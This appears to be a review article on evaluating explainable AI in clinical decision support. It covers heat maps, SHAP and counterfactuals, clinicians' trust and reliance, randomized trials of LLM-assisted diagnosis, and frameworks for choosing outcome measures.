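# Evaluating explainable AI in medicine by its effects on clinicians: trust, reliance and decisions

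## Clinical AI explanations and the limits of model accuracy

Explainable AI (XAI) gives its user some account of how or why it produced an output. In medicine, the user is usually a doctor or nurse, and the output is usually advice about one patient, such as a probable diagnosis, a risk score or a suggested dose. Software that gives clinicians advice or information about a particular patient is called clinical decision support, and it is older than machine learning. Early systems applied rules that people had written down, so anyone who doubted the advice could look up the rule. Modern neural networks have no such rules, and explanation methods are meant to make up for this.

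In a typical case, a radiologist reads a chest X-ray while software displays a finding beside it, "probable pneumothorax" (air between the lung and the chest wall). A heat map over the image colours a patch near the top of the left lung to mark the pixels that most influenced the finding. The map is worth having if the radiologist reads X-rays better with it than without it. She may like the map, and it may highlight where she would have looked anyway, but neither shows that it improves her reading. The model's accuracy doesn't show this either, because in most such systems the software computes the map after the finding. A model that is right about 90 X-rays in 100 is just as accurate with the map switched off. Any benefit to the patient would come from how the radiologist uses the map.

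In *Clinician of the Future 2026*, the publisher Elsevier, which also sells decision support, reports that 49% of the clinicians it surveyed use AI for work. The respondents were 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, and the share was 23 percentage points higher than in 2024, according to Elsevier's press release, *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026). A larger share of doctors than nurses use AI (57% against 41%). Among users, 56% often use general tools such as ChatGPT, and 34% often use tools built for clinical work, up from 22% a year earlier. The 49% covers any use at work, including literature searches, so it is an upper limit on the share of these clinicians who take AI advice about a patient.

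### Forms of explanation

The usual explanation for an image model's output is a heat map. Grad-CAM, the most common method, works backwards from the network's output to estimate how strongly each region of the image raised the score for the finding, then colours the regions accordingly.

For tables of numbers, such as laboratory results, the usual explanation is feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It calculates how much the prediction changes when an input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added. The inputs' shares add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. For example, if the average predicted risk of worsening heart failure is 15% and a patient's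 is 40%, SHAP might attribute 18 percentage points to rising creatinine and 10 to low sodium, and subtract 3 for steady blood pressure.

A prototype model compares the new image with stored examples from its training and shows the closest ones ("this looks like that"). A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the inputs that would have changed the output. For example, the model would have put this patient in the low-risk group if their creatinine had been 1.1 instead of 1.9. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, write out their reasons in prose that can read like a colleague's note. But an LLM generates its reasons in the same way as its answer, and the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer.

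In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a prototype early-warning system for heart failure. Each saw the same patient and prediction with three explanations: SHAP, counterfactuals, and Anchors, which gives a simple rule sufficient for the prediction. Most preferred SHAP because they could take in its chart at a glance, and they found Anchors too superficial. They liked counterfactuals because these suggested possible actions, though Haas and colleagues warn against deriving treatment steps directly from them. The warning is fair because a change that would alter the model's output might not help the patient. The interviews are good evidence of what clinicians want to see, but they cannot show which explanation leads to better decisions, because nobody in the study made a decision that could turn out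 right or wrong.

### What the standard metrics measure

Suppose 1,000 people have a chest X-ray and 20 of them have a pneumothorax. The model's *sensitivity* is the share of those 20 that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of the other 980 that it does not flag, and its *accuracy* is the share of all 1,000 that it classifies correctly. Accuracy is a poor guide when a disease is rare, because a model that never flags anyone would be 98% accurate here but have a sensitivity of zero.

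Most models produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the model flags a patient. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The *area under the curve* (AUC) condenses the plot into one number, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

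Sánchez (2026) reports performance figures for two systems in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. An autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in a trial with 900 people. A sepsis model that hospitals were already using had an AUC of only 0.63 when validated on data from outside its development. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that high accuracy on past records does not establish that a diagnostic tool is useful, because usefulness also depends on who the patients are, where the threshold is set and what consequences each kind of mistake has.

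Explanations have their own technical metrics. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation matches what drove the model's output. A common test for a heat map is to blank out the regions it marks as important and check whether the model's score falls further than when random regions are blanked out. *Sparsity* is how few elements an explanation uses, which matters because three lab values are easier to take in than thirty.

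An explanation's *plausibility*, or how convincing it looks to a person, is different from both of these. Suppose most patients with a pneumothorax in a model's training X-rays already had a chest drain, so the model learned to detect the drain. A faithful heat map would highlight the drain. That would look odd to a radiologist, but it would warn her that the model may miss a pneumothorax in a patient without a drain, which is the case she most needs to catch. A map that highlighted the edge of the lung would look more sensible but would mislead her. Even a perfect faithfulness score, however, doesn't show whether she would notice the highlighted drain at the end of a long list, work out what it implies and overrule the finding.

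### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is an attitude, the user's expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain and matters. *Reliance* is a behaviour, the extent to which the system's advice changes or settles the user's decision. Either can occur without the other. In Business Standard's account of the Elsevier survey, only 37% of clinicians called AI tools trustworthy, and in the United States only 19% did. Since 49% use AI at work, at least 12% of respondents use it without calling it trustworthy. Some doctors, by contrast, trust a system but never change a decision because of it.

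More trust and more reliance are therefore doubtful goals. *Appropriate reliance* is following advice when, and only when, it is better than one's own judgement. *Over-reliance* is following worse advice, and *under-reliance* is ignoring better advice. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and reached a similar position on trust. They want researchers to stop aiming for higher trust overall and to aim for clinicians who accept advice only when trust is warranted, which roughly means when the system's actual quality causes the trust.

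*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, can lead to over-reliance. Training in AI literacy does not reliably remove it. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a model still misled physicians who had this training.

Under-reliance on AI gets less attention than over-reliance and may do as much harm. The conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a keynote in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described his team's randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model had a better AUC than 78% of the radiologists, yet its help did not make them more accurate on average. Rajpurkar attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's output less weight than it deserved. Assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident,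 and uncertain AI advice did harm.

### A hundred cases

A good model can barely improve a doctor's decisions. In an invented example, a doctor alone is right in 80 of 100 cases and a model alone is right in 90. Their mistakes only partly overlap, and the model's effect on the doctor's decisions depends on the cases where only one of them is right.

| Right without help | Cases | Doctor right after seeing the advice |
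|---|---|---|
| Both | 74 | 74 |
| Only the doctor | 6 | 3 |
| Only the model | 16 | 5 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 82 |

In 16 cases she is initially wrong and the model is right, and she accepts its advice in 5. In 6 cases she is initially right and the model is wrong, and she follows it in 3. Her final score is therefore 80 + 5 − 3 = 82. She would have scored 90 by following the model every time. Choosing the correct answer whenever the two disagreed would have given her 96, the highest score possible from choosing between their answers, because both are wrong in the other 4 cases. Most of the shortfall here comes from under-reliance, since she rejects 11 correct suggestions and accepts 3 wrong ones.

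Adding a heat map to the same model does not change the model's score of 90. If the map impresses the clinician and she accepts nearly everything, taking 12 of the 16 good suggestions and all 6 of the bad ones, her score is 80 + 12 − 6 = 86. If the map instead helps her spot bad advice, and she takes 6 of the 16 good suggestions and none of the bad ones, her score is 80 + 6 − 0 = 86. An evaluation that reported only the final score would not distinguish the two maps. But the first has made her worse at catching the model's errors, so if the model deteriorates because of a new scanner or different patients, her accuracy will fall too. The second has made her better at catching errors, but she misses most of the model's benefit. To tell the maps apart, an evaluation needs to record her answer before the advice, the advice itself, her answer after it, and the correct answer. The harm done by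 each kind of mistake matters too, since the table counts a missed tumour and an unnecessary scan as one error each.

### Trials of chatbots with doctors

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports the best-known real case of a gap between a model's performance and that of doctors using it. In this randomized trial, run in November and December 2023, 50 US physicians each had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, a model now several generations old, alongside their usual resources, and the other half had only their usual resources. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the candidate diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final choice and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95%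 confidence interval −4 to 8), which is compatible with a modest benefit or a small harm. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

That last number comes from a secondary comparison based on only three runs through the cases, and the model's estimated 16-point lead over the control group had a confidence interval from 2 to 30 points. "Alone" also slightly overstates what the model did without human help, because the researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds. The physicians typed whatever occurred to them, and Goh and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain part of the gap.

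Later trials have mostly reported better results for doctors assisted by AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) addressed the prompting problem by building a version of GPT-4 into which 70 clinicians pasted the case. The system could compare the clinician's assessment with its own and list where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%, compared with 75% with ordinary resources. The 75% is less reliable as a baseline than it looks, because it comes from the AI-second group's first answers and not from a separate control group.

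*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan, run between December 2024 and May 2025, that 58 physicians completed after taking a course on AI. Those with access to an LLM scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. The paper concludes that training is critical. That may be true, but both groups took the course, so the trial measures the effect of LLM access among trained physicians and cannot show how much the training contributed.

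*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to recording answers the way the invented example does. Its 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, worked through difficult cases, and those in the AI group answered once before and once after seeing suggestions from GPT-5. The right diagnosis was among the top three in 37.2% of answers without AI and 57.5% with it.

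Participants in the AI group initially gave 178 wrong answers in cases where GPT-5 was right. They corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Of 69 answers that were right at first, one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The paper's wording suggests that the 69 include cases in which GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, which would make doctors look harder to mislead than they were. Even so, under-reliance led to far more wrong answers than over-reliance did. The control group had no other reference sources to consult, unlike the controls in the trial by Goh and colleagues, which probably widened the gap between the groups.

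| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above doctors with AI |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

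The nephrology figures are shares of answers with the right diagnosis in the top three, and the others are marks on a grading scheme, so only comparisons within a row mean much. In every row, doctors with AI scored below the AI alone, although in the trial by Everett and colleagues the difference could have been due to chance. A meta-analysis, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), likewise found that clinicians working with an LLM did not always outperform the LLM alone. At least one randomized trial besides Goh's has tested open-ended diagnostic reasoning, the nephrology trial published in June 2026, although Sánchez still described Goh's as the only one that October.

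Results from live care are less encouraging than those from written cases, where the relevant facts have already been gathered. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomized 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an LLM built into the patient record. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed in 2.2% with the LLM and 2.0% without it, with no significant difference in the adjusted analysis. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of the system's most serious alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%, but the clinical officers followed it fully in 19.5%.

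In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient, read the LLM's comments, and then changed the prescriptions for more than half of the patients. They relied on its advice heavily but not very selectively, following recommendations that matched an on-site physician's own decision only slightly more often than those that did not.

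All of these trials compared having an AI tool with having none, or compared different ways of working with the tool. None gave two groups the same advice but explained it to only one, so they cannot show what the explanations contributed.

### Three levels of evaluation

The field still sorts evaluations of explanations the way Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017, by who takes part and how realistic the task is.

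A *functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a stand-in for quality, such as the faithfulness or sparsity of the radiologist's heat map, and a developer can easily repeat this for every version of the software. A *human-grounded* evaluation has people, often lay people, do a simplified task. Volunteers might look at X-rays with heat maps and guess what the model will output. This tests whether the maps convey anything about the model's behaviour but involves no medical judgement. An *application-grounded* evaluation has experts do the real task. Radiologists diagnose patients' X-rays with and without the map, and the researcher counts how often they are right.

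The boundaries are matters of degree. Haas and colleagues had hoped to do an application-grounded study of their heart failure prototype. They interviewed the right experts and used real patient data, but decided against the label because no clinic had yet deployed the system and nobody was treating patients. A radiologist reading a fixed set of old X-rays in a quiet room is closer to the real task, but still without the interruptions or consequences of clinical work.

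Realistic studies are scarce because clinicians' time is expensive. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 cardiac studies that used explanations. Nearly half did not evaluate the explanations, and only 11% drew on feedback from healthcare professionals. Jackson and colleagues looked only at studies in which clinicians used AI advice, and just 2 of the 45 took place in real clinical settings.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend computed measures mainly for kinds of explanation that experiments with people have already validated. If more faithful heat maps have been shown to help radiologists catch a model's mistakes, a developer can reasonably tune the next map for faithfulness without recruiting radiologists each time. Without that evidence, a better faithfulness score shows only that the map reflects the model more closely, and any effect on patients is a guess.

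## Why judge explanations by their effect on clinicians

Researchers disagree about whether medical AI needs explanations. Experiments can settle the factual parts of the disagreement, such as whether a heat map helps a radiologist notice a mistake. But someone who thinks patients have a right to reasons may want explanations whatever the experiments show. An evaluator therefore has to know what an explanation is for before choosing what to measure.

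### Testing the model instead of explaining it

Critics of explanations think careful testing is a better way to check medical AI. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued this in a 2021 article about the "false hope" of explainable AI, reprinted in Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis (2022). They accept that explanations help developers and auditors learn how a model behaves in general, but reject the idea that a doctor can judge a single piece of advice from its explanation.

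Their main reason is what they call the interpretability gap. A heat map shows where the model found something important but not what it found. In their example, the map for a pneumonia model highlights part of a chest X-ray. The model may have responded to a cloudy patch of lung, the outline of the heart, or a texture that has more to do with the X-ray machine than with the disease. The doctor has to guess, and people tend to guess that the model used what they would have used. The critics also cite work in which untrained networks produced reassuring maps. In other work, common kinds of map stayed the same when researchers altered images so that a model misclassified them.

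Much of medicine already works without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieves pain, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes this reasoning as a consistency argument that models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions. Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took clinical trials to show that this was false. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote the philosopher Alex John London, who calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy.

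The comparison with drugs has a weakness, though, because a diagnosis on a screen does nothing until someone acts on it, whereas aspirin relieves pain whether or not the doctor understands it. Hatherley and colleagues base their reply on this difference between a model's accuracy and its benefit to patients. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would serve them better. Experts are especially prone to this, as are people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake or who find it opaque.

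A less accurate model could therefore do more good. The doctor in the earlier example of 100 cases accepted only 5 of the model's 16 useful corrections. A simpler model might offer only 12, but she might accept 8 of them if she understood its reasoning. She would then do better, as long as the model didn't also lead her to give up more right answers. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that this may happen in some cases. They add that giving up accuracy may be unnecessary, since the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models often match complex ones on the structured data common in medicine.

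Hatherley and colleagues favour models that a person can understand directly, and they share most of the critics' doubts about post hoc explanations (those added afterwards), such as heat maps. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* defends them, on the grounds that even an approximate explanation can make clinicians and AI more accurate together.

Validating a model against stored records tests only the model. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, describe a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about 90% accurate after training on sharp, well-lit, centred photographs. In real clinics, many photographs were blurred or off-centre, the system often could not read them, and it became a burden on the nurses. A trial with patients would catch a failure like this. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in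 Evidence-Based Medicine*, quotes the three critics' recommendation that validation show better outcomes for patients. That would measure what doctors and software achieve together. But a trial comparing the tool with no tool, like the chatbot trials, would not show whether the heat map helps.

### Doctors who answer for the decision

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. They want thorough testing by default and treat the need for explanations as a separate matter. They worry mainly about losing control of AI, which can spread through hospitals quickly, serve some groups of patients worse than others, and become unreliable when its input data change. Doctors cannot learn from a completed trial whether the data have changed since it ended.

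They also think the interpretability gap is mostly a problem with images. Glucose and body mass index mean something on their own, unlike a pixel, so a doctor who learns that these two values drove a prediction can consider whether that makes sense for her patient. This seems partly right, but she still doesn't know how the model combined the two values, or whether the glucose result mattered because of the patient's blood sugar or because of who tends to get the test.

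Theunissen and Browning describe a well-known case in which a neural network predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for the population as a whole, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The usual explanation is that hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved more of them. The model had learned a real pattern, so testing its accuracy on similar records would not have revealed the problem. A doctor who saw that asthma had lowered a patient's risk score could have objected. A defender of validation could reply that the model was right about who dies under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs intensive care without testing it for that purpose. Both arguments are sensible, but the second requires someone to notice in advance that the two uses differ.

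Holm also thinks explanations help doctors meet their responsibility to combine the model's output with everything else they know about the patient and to be able to defend the result. But doctors are also responsible for acting on blood tests, and they usually can't explain the chemistry of the assay. They need to know when the test is unreliable, which is a different kind of knowledge. Blackman reviews arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

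Explanations may also make oversight worse. Oakden-Rayner cites several studies in which explanations made clinical users less likely to recognise bad AI decisions, although he calls much of the research on how people work with AI confusing and contradictory. A legal duty to oversee the software, where one exists, is not evidence that explanations help anyone carry it out.

If explanations are meant for oversight, clinicians should catch more errors with them than without. Researchers can test this by planting wrong advice among the cases and counting how often clinicians overrule it. They also have to count how often clinicians overrule good advice, because a doctor who rejected everything would catch every error. To test the continuous monitoring that Cinà and colleagues have in mind, researchers could record how many cases go by before someone reports a systematic fault, such as a pneumothorax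 model that responds to chest drains.

### Reasons owed to patients

Some defenders of explanations would want them even if they changed no decisions. Holm's argument concerns shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together based on the evidence and what matters to the patient. In an example he takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque model ranks treatments for a patient with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. The doctor can describe the side effects and say that the model is accurate, but cannot say why it ranks this operation above less drastic options. Holm thinks the patient then lacks information she needs to choose. He limits the claim to shared decisions and allows that validation may be enough for other decisions.

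Holm's argument could still hold even if a trial found that patients chose the same treatments and lived just as long with an explanation as without one. Many patients would probably agree to the same operation without hearing about its risks, but surgeons still owe them that information.

Researchers can check whether an explanation meets a duty to give reasons. The reasons have to be true, so faithfulness to the model matters a great deal. Holm considers the objection that explanations added to an opaque model may differ from the model's actual reasons. He replies that the ideal gas law also simplifies and still helps people understand gases, but he grants that explanation methods do not yet meet the standard of validated scientific models.

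The reasons given to patients must also justify the recommendation. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish explaining how a judgement came about from justifying it, which means showing why it is a good one. A chart might show that tumour size and age contributed most to the treatment ranking without showing the patient why losing both breasts would be better for her. An evaluation of this kind of claim should therefore test whether patients can say, after the consultation, why the doctor is recommending the treatment and what would have favoured another one.

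*Rethinking explainability (2022)* argues that explainability concerns physicians more than patients, and that its absence brings nothing new to the encounter between them. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other fields. Most people's preferences don't settle what a patient is owed, but they make it harder to claim that patients would insist on reasons even if that meant a worse diagnosis.

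### Information about reliability

Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, think that conventional explanation methods are based on a misunderstanding of how doctors make decisions. In their view, doctors mainly need help judging how reliable each piece of advice is. They call this help reliability metadata, and their examples are calibrated confidence scores, out-of-distribution alerts and relevant reference cases.

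A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, findings with a score of 80% are correct about 80 times in 100. An out-of-distribution alert warns that the patient or image is unlike the model's training data. Reference cases let the doctor compare her patient with earlier ones. Some of the information can also concern the system as a whole. Theunissen and Browning mention a melanoma detection system trained mainly on images of light-skinned people. A dermatologist who knows this can be more careful with its advice about darker skin, even without an explanation of how the network reached a particular answer.

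This proposal supports appropriate reliance better than a heat map does, because the doctor has to decide whether to follow the advice. But a confidence score that is correct on average can be badly wrong for a particular patient. For example, a model might report 1,000 pneumothorax findings, each with 90% confidence, of which 900 are correct. In 800 of them the patient already has a chest drain, and the model is right in 776 (97%). In the other 200 there is no drain, and it is right in only 124 (62%). The score is calibrated over the 1,000 findings, but it is far too high for the patients whose pneumothorax is untreated. A faithful heat map that highlighted the drain might reveal the problem, so heat maps and confidence scores can complement each other.

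Out-of-distribution alerts have problems too. An earlier paper by Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, cited by Cinà and colleagues, found that uncertainty estimates did not reliably detect unfamiliar patients in tables of medical data. Doctors may also misread a probability, just as they misread a heat map. Reliability information therefore needs the same test as an explanation. Ideally, a single experiment would test both by showing one group the advice with a heat map, another the advice with a confidence score, and a third the advice alone. Experiments on confidence displays can show whether doctors become more selective or just more cautious.

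### Warranted trust

A doctor's trust in a system can be well placed by luck. If an attractive display makes her trust every system equally, she will be right to trust the good ones, but their quality won't be the reason she trusts them. Her trust is not warranted in the sense that Alon Jacovi and colleagues proposed in 2021, because it would not fall if the system became worse.

To apply this definition, a researcher can prepare two versions of a model, one deliberately less accurate, and show radiologists both on stored cases, so that no patient is at risk. The screens look alike, and the researcher doesn't tell the radiologists which version they are using. If their trust is warranted, they should trust the less accurate version less. The invented ratings below, on a scale from 0 to 100, show how two heat maps might perform.

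| Display | Trust in the accurate model | Trust in the worse model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| Advice with map A | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Advice with map B | 65 | 40 | 25 |

Map A raises radiologists' trust by about 20 points whichever model they are using, so a study that tested only the accurate model would report it as a success. Map B raises trust in the accurate model by only 5 points but lowers trust in the worse one by 15. With Map B, radiologists trust the accurate model 25 points more than the worse one. The row without a map shows that 5 of those points come from radiologists noticing some of the worse model's errors on their own, so Map B adds 20.

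The change in the model should resemble something that could go wrong in practice. Random errors are easy to produce, but real models more often fail on particular groups of patients, such as those without a chest drain. A map might help radiologists notice one kind of failure and not the other, so the result holds only for the kinds researchers tested. Researchers can also keep the advice the same and replace the maps with ones from an untrained network. If trust stays the same, the radiologists are responding to the presence of a map rather than to what it shows.

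### When a plausible explanation does harm

Theunissen and Browning point out that a confusing explanation can make a user distrust a good system even when its result is accurate, and that a clear explanation of an inaccurate result can produce unwarranted trust. Some researchers call the second problem the white box paradox, in which an explanation meant to help people check an opaque system makes them more likely to follow the system when it is wrong.

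The interpretability gap helps explain how this happens. Suppose the model reports a pneumothorax that isn't there, and the heat map highlights the top of the left lung. The radiologist looks there and sees a faint line, which is really a fold of skin. She might have ignored it without the map. Instead, she takes it for the edge of a collapsed lung, assumes the model detected the same thing, and feels she has checked the finding. But she has only guessed the model's reason and then counted her guess as independent support.

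Persuasive explanations can still improve the average result while the model is good. In the earlier example, only the model was right in 16 cases and only the doctor in 6. A map that makes her 25 percentage points more likely to accept any advice that differs from her own answer gains 4 correct answers (a quarter of 16) and loses 1.5 (a quarter of 6), for a net gain of 2.5. If the hospital then buys a new scanner and the model gets worse, the model might be the only one right in 8 cases and the doctor the only one right in 14. With the same doctor, the same map would then gain 2 correct answers and lose 3.5, for a net loss of 1.5.

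An evaluation should report an explanation's effect on clinicians separately for cases where the AI's advice is right and cases where it is wrong. An average over both depends on how often the advice was right in that study, which may differ at another hospital.

### Writing down the claim

Before designing a study, a researcher should write down exactly what the explanation is supposed to achieve. "The explanation improves trust" is too vague to test. To make the claim usable, the researcher should specify the user, the decision, the cases, what the explanation will be compared with, the change they expect, and the harm that would count against the explanation.

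*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes software used in Copenhagen that analyses calls to the 112 emergency line and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a likely cardiac arrest. The dispatcher then asks again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and decides whether to tell the caller to start chest compressions. Without the software, dispatchers recognise about 75% of cardiac arrests. On past calls, the software alone detected more arrests than dispatchers did, and detected them faster. In a randomized trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who did not.

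The dispatchers rarely responded adequately to the alerts, although they knew how well the software had performed. Amann and colleagues suggest a lack of trust as a possible cause. The software produced many false alarms, and it didn't show which part of the conversation had triggered an alert or give a confidence level. These problems have different remedies. If false alarms are to blame, the dispatchers' distrust may be partly warranted, and an explanation that removed it could do harm.

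Suppose the developers decide to highlight the words in the call that triggered the alert. They could write the claim below. Its thresholds are invented, and emergency doctors would have to set the real ones.

| Part of the claim | Cardiac arrest alerts |
|---|---|
| User | Dispatchers on the Copenhagen emergency line |
| Decision | Whether to tell the caller to start chest compressions, and how soon |
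| Cases | All emergency calls, with separate counts for correct alerts, false alerts and arrests that trigger no alert |
| Comparison | The same alert without highlighted words |
| Expected change | Dispatchers recognise at least 10 more of every 100 arrests that trigger an alert, and start compressions no later |
| Harm that would count against it | More than 5 extra instructions to compress the chest of someone not in cardiac arrest for each extra arrest recognised, or more missed arrests when there is no alert |

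The comparison is between alerts with highlighted words and alerts with no explanation, so that the result reflects the highlighting and not the warning itself. A confidence score would need a separate claim about its effect, since it might help dispatchers dismiss weak alerts without helping them understand strong ones.

Separate counts matter because cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of the calls. Take 10,000 calls with 100 arrests, of which dispatchers recognise 75 without help. Suppose the software flags 85 of the arrests, including 15 that the dispatchers would have missed, and also flags 200 other calls. The highlighted words can then prevent at most 15 missed arrests, but they could make a false alarm more convincing in 200 calls. Missing an arrest is the more serious mistake, because a patient is unlikely to survive 15 minutes of cardiac arrest without compressions. But if the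 claim said only that dispatchers would act on more alerts, an explanation that led them to order compressions after all 285 would count as a complete success, even though 200 of the alerts were false.

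## Choosing a framework and the outcomes to measure

Once researchers have written down what an explanation should achieve, they still have to decide what to measure. At a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, *Explainability in Focus*). Many of these properties overlapped or were the same property under another name. An evaluation framework is meant to shorten this list by defining the properties and giving researchers a way to choose among them.

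### What researchers have measured so far

In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working AI system. They classified each measure by what it captured, regardless of the name the original researchers had given it.

| What the study measured | Studies out of 82 |
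|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 |
| Trust | about 30 |
| Performance on the task | 23 |
| Confidence in one's own decision | 22 |
| Mental effort | 20 |
| Time taken | 12 |
| Satisfaction | 11 |
| Willingness to give the system control of the decision | 2 |

Fewer than a third of the 82 studies measured how well people did the task, although 50 concerned decision support. The last row shows only 2 studies of what Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues call reliance, but their category is narrower than reliance as a behaviour. They put 10 studies of how often people changed their answer or agreed with the system under a separate heading, "explanation power". Researchers have therefore neglected reliance, but less than the last row implies.

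Many of the measurements were also weak. Researchers usually assessed understanding by asking people whether they understood, and people tend to overestimate how well they understand. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants. Most teams wrote their own questionnaires and almost none reused another team's questions, so their results are hard to compare. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues advise researchers who can recruit only a few clinicians to interview them thoroughly instead of running a tiny quantitative study.

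Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues found similar problems in 42 studies published between 2018 and 2023 (*Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*). In 24 of them, the clinicians gave opinions about the explanation but made no decision about a patient. Sixteen studies assessed an explanation without comparing it with anything. Half of the studies reported a positive effect, but 29 of the 42 ran no statistical test, and none registered its plan in advance.

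Even these surveys make the field look better than it is, because they include only studies with human participants. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) reviewed 102 papers that proposed or applied explanation methods for medical images. About 35% evaluated the explanations with computed metrics alone, 8% with a study involving physicians, and 5% with both.

### Six frameworks

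Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues turned their review into a procedure. Researchers first describe the medical setting, the AI model and the explanation, then select the properties that matter in that situation. They check that a measure exists for each property and set aside the properties they can compute without participants. They rank the rest by importance and by how much time participants have, since a doctor with five minutes can't answer 20 questions. Finally, they check that the remaining measures still fit the study's aims. The procedure is sensible, but researchers decide the ranking themselves, so a team could follow every step and still make satisfaction its main outcome.

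*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 studies of decision support tools and proposes a four-phase process for developing new ones. Developers identify everyone with a stake in the tool, agree with them on the clinical problem, build a prototype, and evaluate it. They repeat the last two phases until the tool meets criteria set in advance. The human side of the evaluation covers trust, mental workload, fit with clinical work and usability, but not the quality of clinicians' decisions, which is a serious omission.

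Gambetti and colleagues also want researchers to study patients, and report finding no systematic evaluation of what patients think of these explanations. This is partly because they only included studies that gathered feedback from clinicians. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched more widely and found three studies of how people with a health condition interacted with explanations.

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) presents a 14-item checklist covering clinical, machine and decision attributes. The EQUATOR Network already lists CLIX-M in its catalogue of reporting guidelines, but the checklist's developers describe it as a first step towards standardisation. According to *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, they want prospective validation in clinical settings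 before anyone adopts it as a reporting standard.

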